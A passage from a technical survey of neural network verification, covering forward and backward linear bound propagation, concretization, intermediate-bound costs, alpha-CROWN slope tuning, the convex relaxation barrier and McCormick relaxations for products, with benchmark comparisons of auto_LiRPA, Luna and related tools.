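where P, p, P′ and p′ belong to t. A one-input function with lower line st + b uses the lower bound on t if s is positive and the upper bound if s is negative. On ReLU(x) − x, forward mode produces the same two linear functions as backward mode, and so the same range of [−1, 1].

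Forward and backward mode give different bounds when the graph branches after a relaxation. In the example y = 3t − 2t, forward mode bounds t between 0 and 0.5x + 0.5. The node u = 3t then has the upper bound 1.5x + 1.5, and v = 2t has the lower bound 0, so the upper bound for y reaches 3. The lower bound similarly reaches −2. The resulting interval [−2, 3] is the same as interval arithmetic gives, whereas backward mode returns the exact [0, 1]. Forward mode expresses every bound in terms of x, so after the relaxation it loses the fact that u and v come from the same t. auto_LiRPA has a "dynamic forward" variant that can introduce new variables for nonlinear operations. A variable for t would let 3t − 2t simplify to t.

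Xu and colleagues compare the modes on a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of two ReLUs each, and one output. The first input ranges over [−2, 2] and the second over [−1, 3]. The last row below is the exact output range, found by working through the on/off states of the four ReLUs.

| Method | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | −56 | 32 |
| Forward mode | −56 | 24.3 |
| Backward mode | −42 | 24.3 |
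| Exact range | −33 | 18.9 |

Forward mode improves only the upper bound. Backward mode also improves the lower bound, where the first neuron of the first layer reaches the output by two routes, with coefficients −3.5 and 2. Backward mode adds these coefficients to get −1.5 before it relaxes the neuron. In the upper bound, one route passes through a ReLU whose lower line is zero, so that route drops out, no coefficients cancel, and both modes give the same bound.

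The ordinarily trained Transformer mentioned earlier also shows the difference. Linear bounds computed with forward mode for the internal nodes and a backward pass for the output certified 65.0% of its test sentences against one word replacement. Forward mode alone certified 60.6%, so most of the gain over IBP came from using linear functions rather than from the backward pass. With up to six replacements, the figures were 38.7% with the backward pass and 35.0% without it.

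Computation in backward mode grows with the number of outputs, because its matrices have one row for each output, while computation in forward mode grows with the number of perturbed inputs, because its matrices have one column for each. A classifier for 32 × 32 colour images has 3,072 inputs and may have only ten outputs, so a single backward pass takes far less computation than a forward pass. Xu and colleagues suggest forward mode for models with few inputs and many outputs, such as a generative model that turns a few numbers into an image. Weights add columns only if they are perturbed. Forward mode also bounds every internal node in a single sweep, whereas a backward pass bounds only the node from which it starts.

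### Concretization

Both modes end with a linear function a·x + b for each bound on each output. Finding its smallest or largest value over the perturbation set is much easier than the original problem, and for common sets there is a formula. Suppose the set is a ball of radius ε around x₀ in the ℓₚ norm, which measures the size of a change v as (Σ|vᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p). Zhang and colleagues give the extreme values as

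a·x₀ + b ± ε‖a‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

The norm with exponent q is called the dual norm. It appears because, by Hölder's inequality, changing x by v alters a·x by at most ‖v‖ₚ‖a‖_q, and some change of the allowed size reaches this limit.

Three values of p cover most uses. Take the coefficients a = (3, −4) and ε = 0.1:

- For p = ∞, every coordinate may change by up to ε independently. The dual norm is the sum of absolute values, so the function can move by 0.1 × 7 = 0.7.
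- For p = 2, the ball is round and its own dual. The function can move by 0.1 × 5 = 0.5.
- For p = 1, the coordinates share a total budget of ε. The worst change spends all of it on the largest coefficient, so the function can move by 0.1 × 4 = 0.4.

Enclosing an ℓ2 ball in a box would also give sound bounds, but they would be much looser in high dimensions. With 3,072 inputs, the box can make the ± term up to √3072 (about 55) times larger.

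For a general box with lower limits l and upper limits u, the minimum of a·x + b is a⁺·l + a⁻·u + b, because each coordinate takes its lower limit if its coefficient is positive and its upper limit if the coefficient is negative. If several inputs or weights are perturbed independently, the library finds the extreme value for each separately and adds them.

These formulas are exact for the linear function, so concretization itself adds no error. The coefficients, which auto_LiRPA can return through the option `return_A`, also show where the linear function reaches its extreme. Running the program at that point gives a quick check on tightness. In the example ReLU(x) − x, the upper function is largest at x = −1, where the program's output equals the bound, so no better upper bound exists. The lower function is smallest at x = 1, where the bound is −1 but the program outputs 0. This gap alone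 doesn't prove that the bound is loose, since the true minimum could be at another point.

Word replacement has no such ball, because the set of allowed inputs is a finite list of sentences. A language model represents each word as a vector of numbers, its embedding, and a linear bound is a constant plus one term per word, aᵢ·e(wᵢ), where e(wᵢ) is the embedding of the i-th word. The task is to find the lowest total when at most δ words may be replaced, each by one of its listed synonyms. Trying all combinations would take too long for long sentences. Xu and colleagues use dynamic programming, which solves a problem by filling in a table of smaller ones. Let g(i, j) be the lowest value of the constant plus the first i terms when exactly j of those words have been replaced. Then

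g(i, j) = min( g(i − 1, j) + aᵢ·e(wᵢ), g(i − 1, j − 1) + min aᵢ·e(w′) )

where the inner minimum runs over the synonyms w′ of word i. The first option keeps the word, and the second replaces it with its worst synonym. The lower bound is the smallest of g(n, 0), …, g(n, δ) for a sentence of n words.

For example, let the constant be 0.2 and let three words contribute 0.5, −0.2 and 0.4. Their worst synonyms would contribute 0.1, −0.3 and −0.3. The original sentence scores 0.9. With one replacement, the lowest total is 0.2, from changing the third word. With two, it is −0.2, from changing the first and third. If a positive score means that the classification is correct, the bound proves that no single replacement can change the classification, but it doesn't settle whether two can.

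The limit δ makes a difference to the proofs. The interval method that Xu and colleagues applied to these models must allow every word to change at once, so it certified the same share of sentences whether the limit was one replacement or six. The table works for any network because it uses only the final linear function, not the layers that produced it.

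## Intermediate bounds and their cost in time and memory

For the backward pass described above, every nonlinear node must already have a numeric range for its input. These ranges are called intermediate bounds, or pre-activation bounds. In standard CROWN, they take far more computation than the final pass. The method a library uses to obtain them largely determines how tight the result is and how large a network fits on a GPU.

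### What a loose range does

A ReLU is unstable if its input t lies in a range [l, u] with l < 0 < u. The upper line is then u(t − l)/(u − l), and it is farthest from the ReLU at t = 0, where the gap is −lu/(u − l). The gap is 0.5 on [−1, 1] and 2 on [−4, 4]. If l ≥ 0 or u ≤ 0, the ReLU is stable, meaning it is linear on the whole range and needs no approximation. A tighter range therefore narrows the gap at unstable ReLUs and makes some of them stable.

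The earlier example with y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂ shows both effects if we add ReLU(t) as the output, where t = y₁ + y₂ + 3 and x₁ and x₂ are in [−1, 1]. Since t equals 2x₁ + 3, its true range is [1, 5] and the ReLU is always on. But interval bounds give t the range [−1, 7], so the ReLU appears unstable.

| How t is bounded | How the output is bounded | Range for t | Range for the output |
|---|---|---|---|
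| intervals | intervals | [−1, 7] | [0, 7] |
| intervals | backward pass | [−1, 7] | [1, 5.25] |
| backward pass | backward pass | [1, 5] | [1, 5] |

In the second row, the upper line is 7(t + 1)/8 and the lower line is t. In terms of the input, the upper line is 1.75x₁ + 3.5, which reaches 5.25. The backward pass recovers most of the tightness lost by using intervals, but it can't correct a relaxation chosen for too wide a range.

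### Ways to get the ranges

The tightest standard method for computing intermediate bounds runs a separate backward pass for each nonlinear node. CROWN starts with the nodes nearest the input. Once it has bounds on the inputs to the first ReLU layer, it can relax those ReLUs and run another backward pass from the inputs of the second layer, and so on up to the output. Each pass bounds a whole layer at once, so for a layer with n neurons it starts from an n × n identity matrix.

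*Certified but Private* (2026) gives CROWN's running time as O(m²n³) for a network with m layers of n neurons. The pass that starts at layer k performs about k multiplications of n × n matrices, so all the passes together perform about m²/2. Each multiplication takes about n³ operations. Doubling the width therefore makes CROWN eight times slower, and doubling the depth makes it four times slower.

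Methods that need less computation get all the ranges in a single forward sweep, using either intervals or forward linear bounds, and then run one backward pass from the output. Xu and colleagues call these hybrids IBP+Backward and Forward+Backward. IBP+Backward generalises an earlier method, CROWN-IBP, and auto_LiRPA still uses that name for it.

The table gives the approximate number of ordinary network runs that each mode is equivalent to, ignoring constant factors. Dₓ is the number of perturbed inputs, D_y the number of outputs, and N the number of neurons that need bounds, including the outputs. The last three columns apply the formulas to an image classifier with 3,072 inputs, 50,000 hidden neurons, and 10 outputs; a small controller with 5 inputs, 300 hidden neurons, and 5 outputs; and a generator with 50,000 hidden neurons that turns 5 numbers into an image with 3,072 values.

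| Mode | Ranges from | Output from | Cost | Classifier | Controller | Generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | intervals | intervals | constant | about 2 | about 2 | about 2 |
| IBP+Backward | intervals | backward | D_y | 10 | 5 | 3,072 |
| Forward | forward | forward | Dₓ | 3,072 | 5 | 5 |
| Forward+Backward | forward | backward | Dₓ + D_y | 3,082 | 10 | 3,077 |
| CROWN | backward | backward | N | 50,010 | 305 | 53,072 |

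For the classifier, IBP+Backward needs by far the least computation of the modes that use linear bounds, which is why Xu and colleagues chose it for training. It works best on networks trained to have tight intervals. On an ordinarily trained classifier the intervals may be too loose, and CROWN is worth the extra computation if it fits in memory. The controller is small enough for full CROWN, even over many small boxes. For the generator, forward mode needs about six hundred times less computation than any mode with a backward pass. On a GPU, the differences in running time can be smaller than the differences in computation because the GPU processes many rows of a coefficient matrix in parallel, but memory use still grows with the number of rows.

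Measurements by Xu and colleagues roughly match the formula for IBP+Backward. They trained a ResNeXt on CIFAR-10, which has ten image classes. IBP took 2.2 times as long as ordinary training and used 2.4 times the memory, while IBP+Backward took 9.0 times as long and used 9.2 times the memory. On a version of ImageNet with 200 classes, IBP+Backward ran out of memory on all four of their networks. Xu and colleagues avoided this by making the training loss the graph's only output (loss fusion), which reduces D_y to 1.

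### Skipping passes

Many of the backward passes in full CROWN are unnecessary. LeCates and Wu describe how Luna avoids some of them. It first runs IBP over the whole graph and then applies these rules:

- If the intervals already show that a ReLU is stable, Luna keeps its interval and leaves it out of the backward pass. A tighter range would change nothing, because the relaxation is already exact.
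- If a layer has no unstable neurons, Luna skips its pass entirely.
- If a linear layer depends only on the input, Luna also skips its pass, because intervals are exact for a single linear layer on a box.

If 1,000 of a layer's 10,000 ReLUs are unstable, the first rule cuts the starting matrix from 10,000 rows to 1,000. It saves much less in the deep layers of an ordinarily trained network, where the intervals are often so wide that nearly every ReLU looks unstable. The rule doesn't apply to smooth functions such as sigmoid, because their relaxation improves whenever the range narrows.

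LeCates and Wu extend the third rule to nodes whose ancestors are all affine, arguing that intervals are exact there too. Intervals are not always exact at such nodes. In the example above, t depends on the input only through affine operations, yet its interval is [−1, 7] instead of [1, 5]. The resulting bounds are still sound, but they can be looser than necessary.

Users of auto_LiRPA can also supply ranges. The argument `interm_bounds` fixes the ranges of chosen layers without recomputing them, and `reference_bounds` makes the library compute its own ranges and keep the tighter of the two. This helps when a verifier splits a box into many parts, because a range that holds on the whole box also holds on every part. If a range in `interm_bounds` is too narrow, the result can be unsound.

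### What fills the memory

A layer with 64 channels of 32 × 32 values has 65,536 neurons. If a library stored every coefficient between two such layers, a single matrix would take 17 GB in 32-bit numbers, and CROWN needs one such matrix for the lower bound and one for the upper.

Most of those coefficients are zero in a convolutional network, because each neuron depends only on a small window of the previous layer. With a 3 × 3 kernel, storing just the windows takes 151 MB. Storing the kernel once takes 147 KB, since a convolution uses the same weights at every position. A single kernel is no longer enough once the pass crosses a layer of unstable ReLUs, because each ReLU scales its coefficients by its own slope. The windows also widen as the pass goes back, from 3 × 3 to 5 × 5 after a second convolution, so they save less memory over a full matrix with depth. Where the architecture allows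 it, auto_LiRPA uses the window format, which it calls patches.

Batching multiplies memory use because each part of a split problem has its own ranges and coefficients. The verifier must also store the parts it hasn't yet decided. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) reports that some α,β-CROWN runs on handwritten-digit classifiers ran out of memory before reaching the limit of 120 seconds per property. More memory or different settings might have let them finish.

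Tunable slopes also use memory. The linear lower bound of an unstable ReLU can have any slope between 0 and 1, and α-CROWN tunes these slopes by gradient descent. The best slope for one output may be poor for another, so the library stores a separate set for each output and batch element. If it also tunes the intermediate bounds, it stores a set for every neuron where a backward pass starts. A pass that starts at 10,000 neurons and crosses a layer of 10,000 unstable ReLUs then needs 100 million slopes.

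auto_LiRPA tunes only the bounds of the last layer by default, according to its *Bound Options*. The option `use_shared_alpha` makes all neurons in a starting layer share one set of slopes, which saves memory on very large models but loosens the bounds slightly. α,β-CROWN tunes the intermediate and final bounds together, according to its developers in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026).

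### Two ways to use two GPUs

Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapted two techniques from large-model training to auto_LiRPA and α,β-CROWN, and tested both on two 48 GB GPUs.

In tensor parallelism, each GPU stores part of every weight matrix and the matching part of every coefficient matrix. The GPUs compute separately and add their partial results when needed. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested this on a network with 4,096 inputs, one hidden layer of 262,144 ReLUs and one output. Its first weight matrix takes about 4 GB. They ran CROWN on a batch of 2,048 inputs and measured peak memory of 26,826 MB on a single GPU and 13,513 MB on each of two.

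On deeper networks the bounds became looser. Some ReLUs then lie inside the sharded parts of the network, and exact backward passes for their ranges would need communication between the GPUs at every step. Vorobyov and Ilyushin used intervals for these ranges instead. They compared the results with ordinary CROWN on three digit classifiers with layers of 256 neurons:

| Network | Largest change in a lower bound | Largest change in an upper bound |
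|---|---|---|
| 256 × 2 | 0.00000006 | 0.00000006 |
| 256 × 4 | 5.64 | 3.98 |
| 256 × 6 | 792 | 750 |

All the bounds were still sound, but a bound that has loosened by several hundred is unlikely to prove anything about a classifier's scores. Both runs used the same weights and inputs, so the last row also shows how much looser a six-layer network's bounds can become when intervals replace even some of the backward intermediate bounds.

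The other technique, fully sharded data parallelism, splits only the stored weights. The GPUs assemble each layer's full weight matrix just before the pass reaches that layer and delete it immediately afterwards. Each GPU does the same arithmetic as a single-GPU run, and the bounds were bitwise identical in all eight tests. On networks with layers of at least 4,096 neurons, peak memory fell by 34–39%, for example from 16,726 to 10,232 MB with eight layers. With layers of 1,024 neurons or fewer, the saving was negligible.

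Fully sharding the weights saves less memory than tensor parallelism because each GPU still holds all the coefficient matrices. Take a network with d weight matrices of size h × h, and suppose C coefficient matrices of that size are in memory at once. A single GPU holds about (d + C)h² numbers. With P GPUs and fully sharded weights, each holds about (d/P + 1 + C)h², and only the first term shrinks as P grows. For four layers on two GPUs, the formula predicts a saving of 12–21%, but the measured saving was about 34%. Vorobyov and Ilyushin attribute the difference to overheads that the formula leaves out. They didn't test more than two GPUs.

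In branch-and-bound, the slopes used most of the memory, not the weights or the coefficient matrices. For the 256 × 6 network, the weights take about 1.5 MB and the slopes about 1.5 GB. With 4,096 parts per batch, sharding the weights raised peak memory from 1,537 to 1,541 MB, because communication needed more memory than sharding saved. Sharding also didn't help with a large residual network for CIFAR-100, which had about 95 MB of weights and more than 4 GB of slopes. Early runs had suggested a 27-fold advantage for sharding, but the single-GPU version was automatically enlarging its batches, so the two versions were doing different amounts of work. The obvious next step is to split the slopes across GPUs, which Vorobyov and Ilyushin leave to future work.

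### The largest networks so far

Parameter count and neuron count are different obstacles to computing bounds. LeCates and Wu used α-CROWN in both Luna and auto_LiRPA to bound fully connected networks with up to 67 million parameters and only two inputs. On an 80 GB GPU, both libraries finished all 32 test cases, with Luna averaging 14 seconds and auto_LiRPA 21. On CPUs with a 300-second limit, Luna finished all 32 and auto_LiRPA finished 20.

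The number of neurons is harder to scale, because it sets the number of rows in CROWN's intermediate passes. The largest networks in the 2025–2026 work are the image classifiers ResNet50, with 2.94 million neurons, and VGG-16, with 13.6 million. In *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks*, Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) ran DeepPoly, a method equivalent to CROWN, on both networks with a system called Scepter. None of the other DeepPoly implementations they tested, including auto_LiRPA, completed either network. The largest network that any of those completed was a ResNet34 with about 968,000 neurons.

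Scepter gets its speed by determining only once, before computing any bounds, which coefficients can be nonzero and how to store them. A general library does this at every step, often leaving the GPU idle. Because the answers depend on the architecture but not on the weights or the input box, Scepter can work them out in advance and generate a program that runs only the arithmetic. It can also process neurons in groups and free each group's large matrices before starting the next. On networks that both could handle, Scepter was 5.69 times faster than auto_LiRPA on average. In exact arithmetic its bounds are identical to those of the general program it specialises, so on a network as deep as VGG-16 they may still be too loose to prove a useful property.

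α,β-CROWN took first place at VNN-COMP 2026 on a GPU with 24 GB of memory. It entered every benchmark, including one named after VGG-16, but an entry there doesn't require full CROWN on the whole network. A tool also scores by finding a counterexample, and it can use cheaper intermediate bounds whenever they are tight enough to prove the property.

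## Functions of one variable and slopes tuned by gradient descent

To bound a nonlinear function on an input range [l, u], a library needs one line above the function and one below it. These are usually chords, which join the function's values at the two ends of the range, or tangents, which touch the curve at one point. A convex function, which curves upwards like the exponential, lies below its chord and above all its tangents. A concave function, which curves downwards like the logarithm, lies above its chord and below all its tangents.

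### Convex functions and ReLU

For a convex function on [l, u], the chord is the lowest line that stays above the curve, so the upper bound is fixed. The lower bound can be the tangent at any point d. For the exponential, this tangent is eᵈ(1 + t − d), which is tight near d and loose far from it. If a later node divides by the exponential, d must also be less than l + 1. Otherwise the tangent reaches zero within the range, and the library can no longer rule out a division by zero.

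ReLU is also convex, and the upper line of an unstable ReLU is its chord. ReLU has no single tangent at its corner, but any line αt with a slope α between 0 and 1 stays at or below it, because αt is at most t for positive t and at most 0 for negative t. A slope of 1.1 would put the line above the ReLU for positive t, and a slope of −0.1 would do so for negative t.

Standard CROWN chooses α by a fixed rule. LeCates and Wu use α = 1 if u ≥ |l| and α = 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the two lines. On [−1, 3], the area is 2 with α = 1 and 6 with α = 0.

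### S-shaped functions and sine

Tanh is convex for negative inputs and concave for positive ones. If the range lies on one side of zero, the rules for chords and tangents apply directly. If it contains zero, the chord may cross the curve, so the library uses a tangent that passes through an end point. On [−2, 2], the line through the left end point (−2, −0.96) touches the curve at about t = 0.77 and lies above tanh on the whole range. Tangents that touch further to the right are also valid, but the tangent at 0.5 is not, because its value at t = −2 is −1.50, which is below the curve. The lower line is the upper line reflected through the origin. No formula gives the touching point, so Luna finds the equivalent point for the sigmoid by binary search in a table of precomputed values.

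On a lopsided range such as [−0.1, 5], the chord of tanh stays below the curve and is a tighter bound than the tangent through the right end point, so it helps to test the chord first.

Sine switches between concave and convex at every multiple of π; it is concave on [0, π] and convex on [−π, 0]. On a range that contains both kinds of region, Li and colleagues use tangents for both lines. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, handle ranges that cover several periods and test the chord first. If the chord fails, their lower line can touch the curve on the way down to the first trough in the range and slope downwards, passing below all later troughs. It can also touch the curve on the way up from the last trough and slope upwards. The horizontal line at −1, which touches every trough, lies between these two options.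 The position of the touching point is a single number that determines which line in this family is used. They derive a similar family for GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU.

### Why wide ranges give loose lines

The table shows the vertical distance between the upper and lower lines at t = 0. For the exponential, the lower line is the tangent at 0.

| Function | [−0.5, 0.5] | [−1, 1] | [−2, 2] | [−4, 4] |
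|---|---|---|---|---|
| tanh | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.82 |
| ReLU | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| exponential | 0.13 | 0.54 | 2.76 | 26.3 |

For a smooth function on a narrow range, halving the range cuts the gap between the upper and lower linear bounds to about a quarter or less. For ReLU, it only halves the gap until the range no longer contains zero, when the gap disappears. On very wide ranges, the bounding lines for tanh flatten towards the constants −1 and 1, so the relaxation is hardly tighter than an interval bound.

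The backward pass multiplies these gaps by each node's coefficients and adds them up. *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods* (Tang, 2022) formalizes this for relaxations with two parallel lines and bounds the total error in terms of the distance between the lines in each layer.

But a small gap at each node does not guarantee the best final bound. For a ReLU on [−1, 1], every lower-line slope from 0 to 1 gives the same area between the bounding lines, yet the final bounds differ greatly. All three functions in the next table have a true minimum of 0 on [−1, 1].

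| Function | Linear lower bound | Its minimum on [−1, 1] | Best slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x) | αx | −α | 0 |
| ReLU(x) − 0.5x | (α − 0.5)x | −\|α − 0.5\| | 0.5 |
| ReLU(x) − x | (α − 1)x | −(1 − α) | 1 |

No fixed rule suits all three, because the best slope depends on how the rest of the graph uses the neuron. Minimising the area can make a backward pass looser than interval arithmetic. On [−1, 2], this rule sets the slope to 1, which gives ReLU(x) ≥ −1, while interval arithmetic gives ReLU(x) ≥ 0. Tang's algorithm therefore computes both ranges at each layer and keeps the tighter limits.

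### Tuning the slopes

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, introduced α-CROWN, the slope-tuning method mentioned earlier. For a lower bound, it tries to solve

max over α of ( min over x of L(x, α) )

where L(x, α) is the linear lower bound that CROWN produces with slopes α, and each slope lies between 0 and 1. The inner minimum is the concretization step, which has a formula for common perturbation sets, so only the search over α remains. It proceeds as follows:

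1. Run CROWN with its fixed rule and use those slopes as the starting point.
2. Run the backward pass with the current slopes and concretize the result.
3. Differentiate the bound with respect to every slope, as in ordinary network training.
4. Move each slope a small step in the direction that improves the bound, then reset any slope below 0 to 0 and any slope above 1 to 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a fixed number of iterations.

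Resetting the slopes keeps every line valid, so the bound is sound after each iteration and the user can stop at any time. But the search is nonconvex and may miss the best slopes.

For ReLU(x) − x on [−1, 1], the lower bound is −(1 − α), and its derivative with respect to the slope α is 1. With a step size of 0.5, α goes from 0 to 0.5 to 1, and the bound rises from −1 to −0.5 to 0, the exact minimum. The next step would move α to 1.5, but the reset returns it to 1.

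A linear program can impose both ReLU(t) ≥ 0 and ReLU(t) ≥ t together with the chord, which confines each ReLU to a triangle. CROWN can use only one lower line per pass, αt, which is a weighted average of the lines 0 and t with weights 1 − α and α. The slope α therefore sets how much each constraint contributes. With the same intermediate bounds, the best slopes give the same bound as the linear program.

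α-CROWN can also do better than such a program, because the intermediate bounds depend on slopes too. A gradient step can narrow the range of an inner neuron, which improves that neuron's chord and then the output bound. A linear program must hold these ranges fixed, since the problem is no longer linear if they vary. In an example by Xu, Zhang and colleagues, the linear program at first gave a much tighter bound than untuned CROWN, but α-CROWN soon overtook it. A new linear program built on the tuned ranges was only slightly tighter than α-CROWN. They put the speed advantage of α-CROWN over a linear program at one to two orders of magnitude.

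Tuning also works for smooth functions, where the parameter is the point at which a tangent line touches the curve. Shi, Jin and colleagues compared methods on the first 100 test images of handwritten digits, using networks with sigmoid or tanh activations. DeepPoly and CROWN use different fixed lines for these S-shaped functions. The table gives the number of images for which each method proved the classification robust. The last column counts the images on which an attack failed, so no sound method can prove more images robust than that.

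| Network | DeepPoly | CROWN | Tuned lines | Attack failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, 6 layers of 100 | 30 | 53 | 62 | 93 |
| Sigmoid, small convolutional | 30 | 65 | 84 | 97 |
| Tanh, 6 layers of 100 | 38 | 18 | 65 | 94 |
| Tanh, 9 layers of 100 | 18 | 44 | 58 | 96 |

Shi, Jin and colleagues trained GELU, sigmoid, tanh and sine networks with four layers of 100 neurons on CIFAR-10. They kept only images that untuned CROWN could not verify and for which an attack found no adversarial example. Out of 100 such images, tuning verified 44 for the GELU network, 28 for sigmoid, 25 for tanh and only 4 for sine. Neither set of fixed lines was better on every network, and tuned lines did better than both on all four.

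### Choices an implementation must make

The definition of α-CROWN does not settle several design choices, and LeCates and Wu describe those they made for Luna. The first is whether an output's lower and upper bounds share slopes. Although a ReLU's upper line is fixed, the upper bound also depends on α because a neuron with a negative coefficient contributes its lower line. For example, the upper bound on x − ReLU(x) is 1 − α. The best slopes for the two bounds typically differ, so Luna runs two optimisations with separate slopes, one to raise the lower bounds and one to reduce the upper bounds. S-shaped functions usually need two parameters per neuron in each optimisation, since both of their lines can move, but Luna tunes only ReLU slopes.

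Luna also keeps separate slopes for each intermediate pass and labels each set with its ReLU layer and the node where the pass began. It creates slopes only for neurons that interval bounds classify as unstable.

Luna's objective contains only the output bounds, but these depend on the inner ranges, so the gradient still reaches the slopes of the intermediate passes. LeCates and Wu decided against rewarding tight inner ranges directly because that goal can conflict with tight output bounds, and the balance between the two would need adjusting for each network.

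With this objective, a gradient step can loosen an inner range, which may make more neurons unstable and worsen later bounds. Luna prevents this by keeping the tightest range computed for each neuron. If the new lower limit is −2 and the best earlier one is −1.5, the rest of the computation uses −1.5, which is sound because both limits are valid. The ordinary gradient with respect to the new limit would then be zero, because a small change in −2 has no effect on the result, and the slopes that produced it could not be corrected. Luna therefore passes the gradient through as if the replacement had not happened (straight-through estimation).

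### Luna against auto_LiRPA

LeCates and Wu compared α-CROWN in Luna and auto_LiRPA on 11 benchmarks from the 2025 verification competition. Both libraries ran 20 iterations with a learning rate of 0.5 and otherwise default settings. On 40 CPU cores with a limit of 300 seconds, Luna finished 1,974 of 2,004 instances and auto_LiRPA finished 1,887. Most of the difference came from CIFAR-100 image classifiers, where Luna finished 170 of 200 instances and auto_LiRPA finished 100. Luna's output ranges were narrower on average on five benchmarks, equal on four and slightly wider on two.

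On an 80 GB GPU, both libraries finished every benchmark, and Luna was roughly two to three times faster. The table shows six of them.

| Benchmark | Luna, width | auto_LiRPA, width | Luna, seconds | auto_LiRPA, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | 863.74 | 879.27 | 3.94 | 13.06 |
| Approximate controllers | 43.44 | 48.35 | 4.95 | 11.92 |
| CIFAR-100 | 4.23 | 4.23 | 13.32 | 25.37 |
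| CORA image classifiers | 12,073.44 | 12,067.99 | 5.25 | 11.93 |
| Sentence classifiers | 18.82 | 18.82 | 2.27 | 8.38 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 293.12 | 303.24 | 14.45 | 21.22 |

Much of Luna's GPU speed-up probably comes from faster start-up. On 10 of the 11 benchmarks, auto_LiRPA took about 5 to 9 seconds longer than Luna, whatever the size of the network. In a separate test on tiny networks, Luna took 0.5 seconds and auto_LiRPA 4.8. A Python program that loads the library once and computes thousands of bounds would gain less from switching to Luna. The CPU results on CIFAR-100 are better evidence of faster computation. On the instances that both libraries finished, Luna averaged 45 seconds and auto_LiRPA 137.

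Some of the difference in width may also arise because, by default, auto_LiRPA tunes only the final bounds while Luna tunes the intermediate ones too. LeCates and Wu attribute some differences on the collision avoidance networks to the optimisation. Where the bounds are small, the objective is nearly flat around its best value, and the two libraries reach different slopes.

### The limit of relaxing one neuron at a time

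Better slopes cannot remove all of the looseness. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) studied the tightest convex relaxation of each nonlinear function on its own, which for ReLU is the triangle. Solving the resulting linear programs exactly for image classifiers took more than 22 CPU-years, and the certified radii were only slightly larger than those from a fast approximate method. The smallest perturbations that an attack found were still 1.5 to 5 times larger than the certified radii.

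A weak attack could also cause a gap like this, but in some comparisons Salman and colleagues had exact answers from integer programming, and the optimal relaxation did not come much closer to those either. They call this limit a convex relaxation barrier. It also applies to α-CROWN, which gives tighter bounds than a linear program only if the program's intermediate bounds are looser than they could be.

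The barrier already appears with two neurons. Let x₁ and x₂ lie in [−1, 1] and consider

f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

Both ReLU inputs have the exact range [−2, 2], so the chords are (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 and (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1. Their sum, x₁ + 2, reaches 3, but the true maximum of f is 2. The bound is loose because the chords can't both be exact at the same point. If x₁ + x₂ is 2, then x₁ − x₂ is 0, where the second chord is 1 too high. Tuning has no effect because both coefficients are positive, so the bound uses only the upper lines, which are fixed.

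A multi-neuron relaxation adds constraints that involve several neurons at once. In this example, the constraint f ≤ x₁ + 1 is valid because f is convex and equals x₁ + 1 at all four corners of the square. This constraint gives the exact maximum, 2. Verifiers can add such constraints, called cutting planes, while they split a problem into parts.

*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) still treats one neuron at a time, but it relaxes a ReLU as a function of all the inputs to its weighted sum, which keeps information that the range of the sum loses. In the example, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) is at most x₂ + 1 because x₁ is at most 1, and ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is similarly at most 1 − x₂. These two bounds also add up to 2. In experiments on image classifiers, a fast propagation method based on this idea outperformed the strongest possible method restricted by the barrier.

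How well a relaxation works also depends on how the network represents its function. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) studies which functions can be computed by a ReLU network on which a given relaxation is exact. Every continuous piecewise linear function of one variable has a network with one ReLU layer on which multi-neuron relaxations are exact. For convex functions of one variable, the triangle relaxation is exact on exponentially more networks than DeepPoly's pair of lines.

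*Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) proves that multi-neuron relaxations are in general incomplete, however much computation they use. They become complete if the verifier first rewrites the network in an equivalent form or splits the input set into convex pieces.

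## Matrix multiplication, division and softmax

The relaxations in the last section are for functions of one variable, but multiplication has two inputs. If only one is uncertain, as in Wt with a fixed matrix W, the product is linear in t and the backward rule for affine operations adds no error. If x and y both vary, the product xy is neither convex nor concave, since it equals x² along the line y = x and −x² along y = −x. The rules for chords and tangents therefore don't cover it.

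Products of two uncertain values are common:

- Attention, the central operation of a Transformer, turns each word into a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. The dot product of one word's query with another word's key is a score. Softmax converts the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the output is the sum of the value vectors multiplied by these weights. If the input is uncertain, so are all of these quantities. Attention therefore contains two products of uncertain matrices, with a softmax between them.
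- The gates of an LSTM multiply its memory by numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the same text.
- A perturbed weight usually multiplies a value that is uncertain too.
- A car's velocity along a map axis is its speed times the cosine of its heading. In an electrical grid, the power on a line depends on the product of the voltages at its two ends. Shi, Jin and colleagues verified graphs that combine a neural network with power-flow constraints.

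### The four McCormick planes

Suppose x lies in [lx, ux] and y lies in [ly, uy]. Then x − lx and y − ly are both at least zero, and so is their product:

(x − lx)(y − ly) = xy − ly·x − lx·y + lx·ly ≥ 0

Isolating xy gives a plane that lies below xy on the whole box. The other three pairs of nonnegative factors give another plane below and two planes above. Optimisation researchers call these four the McCormick planes.

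| Starting inequality | Plane | Exact on the edges |
|---|---|---|
| (x − lx)(y − ly) ≥ 0 | xy ≥ ly·x + lx·y − lx·ly | x = lx and y = ly |
| (ux − x)(uy − y) ≥ 0 | xy ≥ uy·x + ux·y − ux·uy | x = ux and y = uy |
| (x − lx)(uy − y) ≥ 0 | xy ≤ uy·x + lx·y − lx·uy | x = lx and y = uy |
| (ux − x)(y − ly) ≥ 0 | xy ≤ ly·x + ux·y − ux·ly | x = ux and y = ly |

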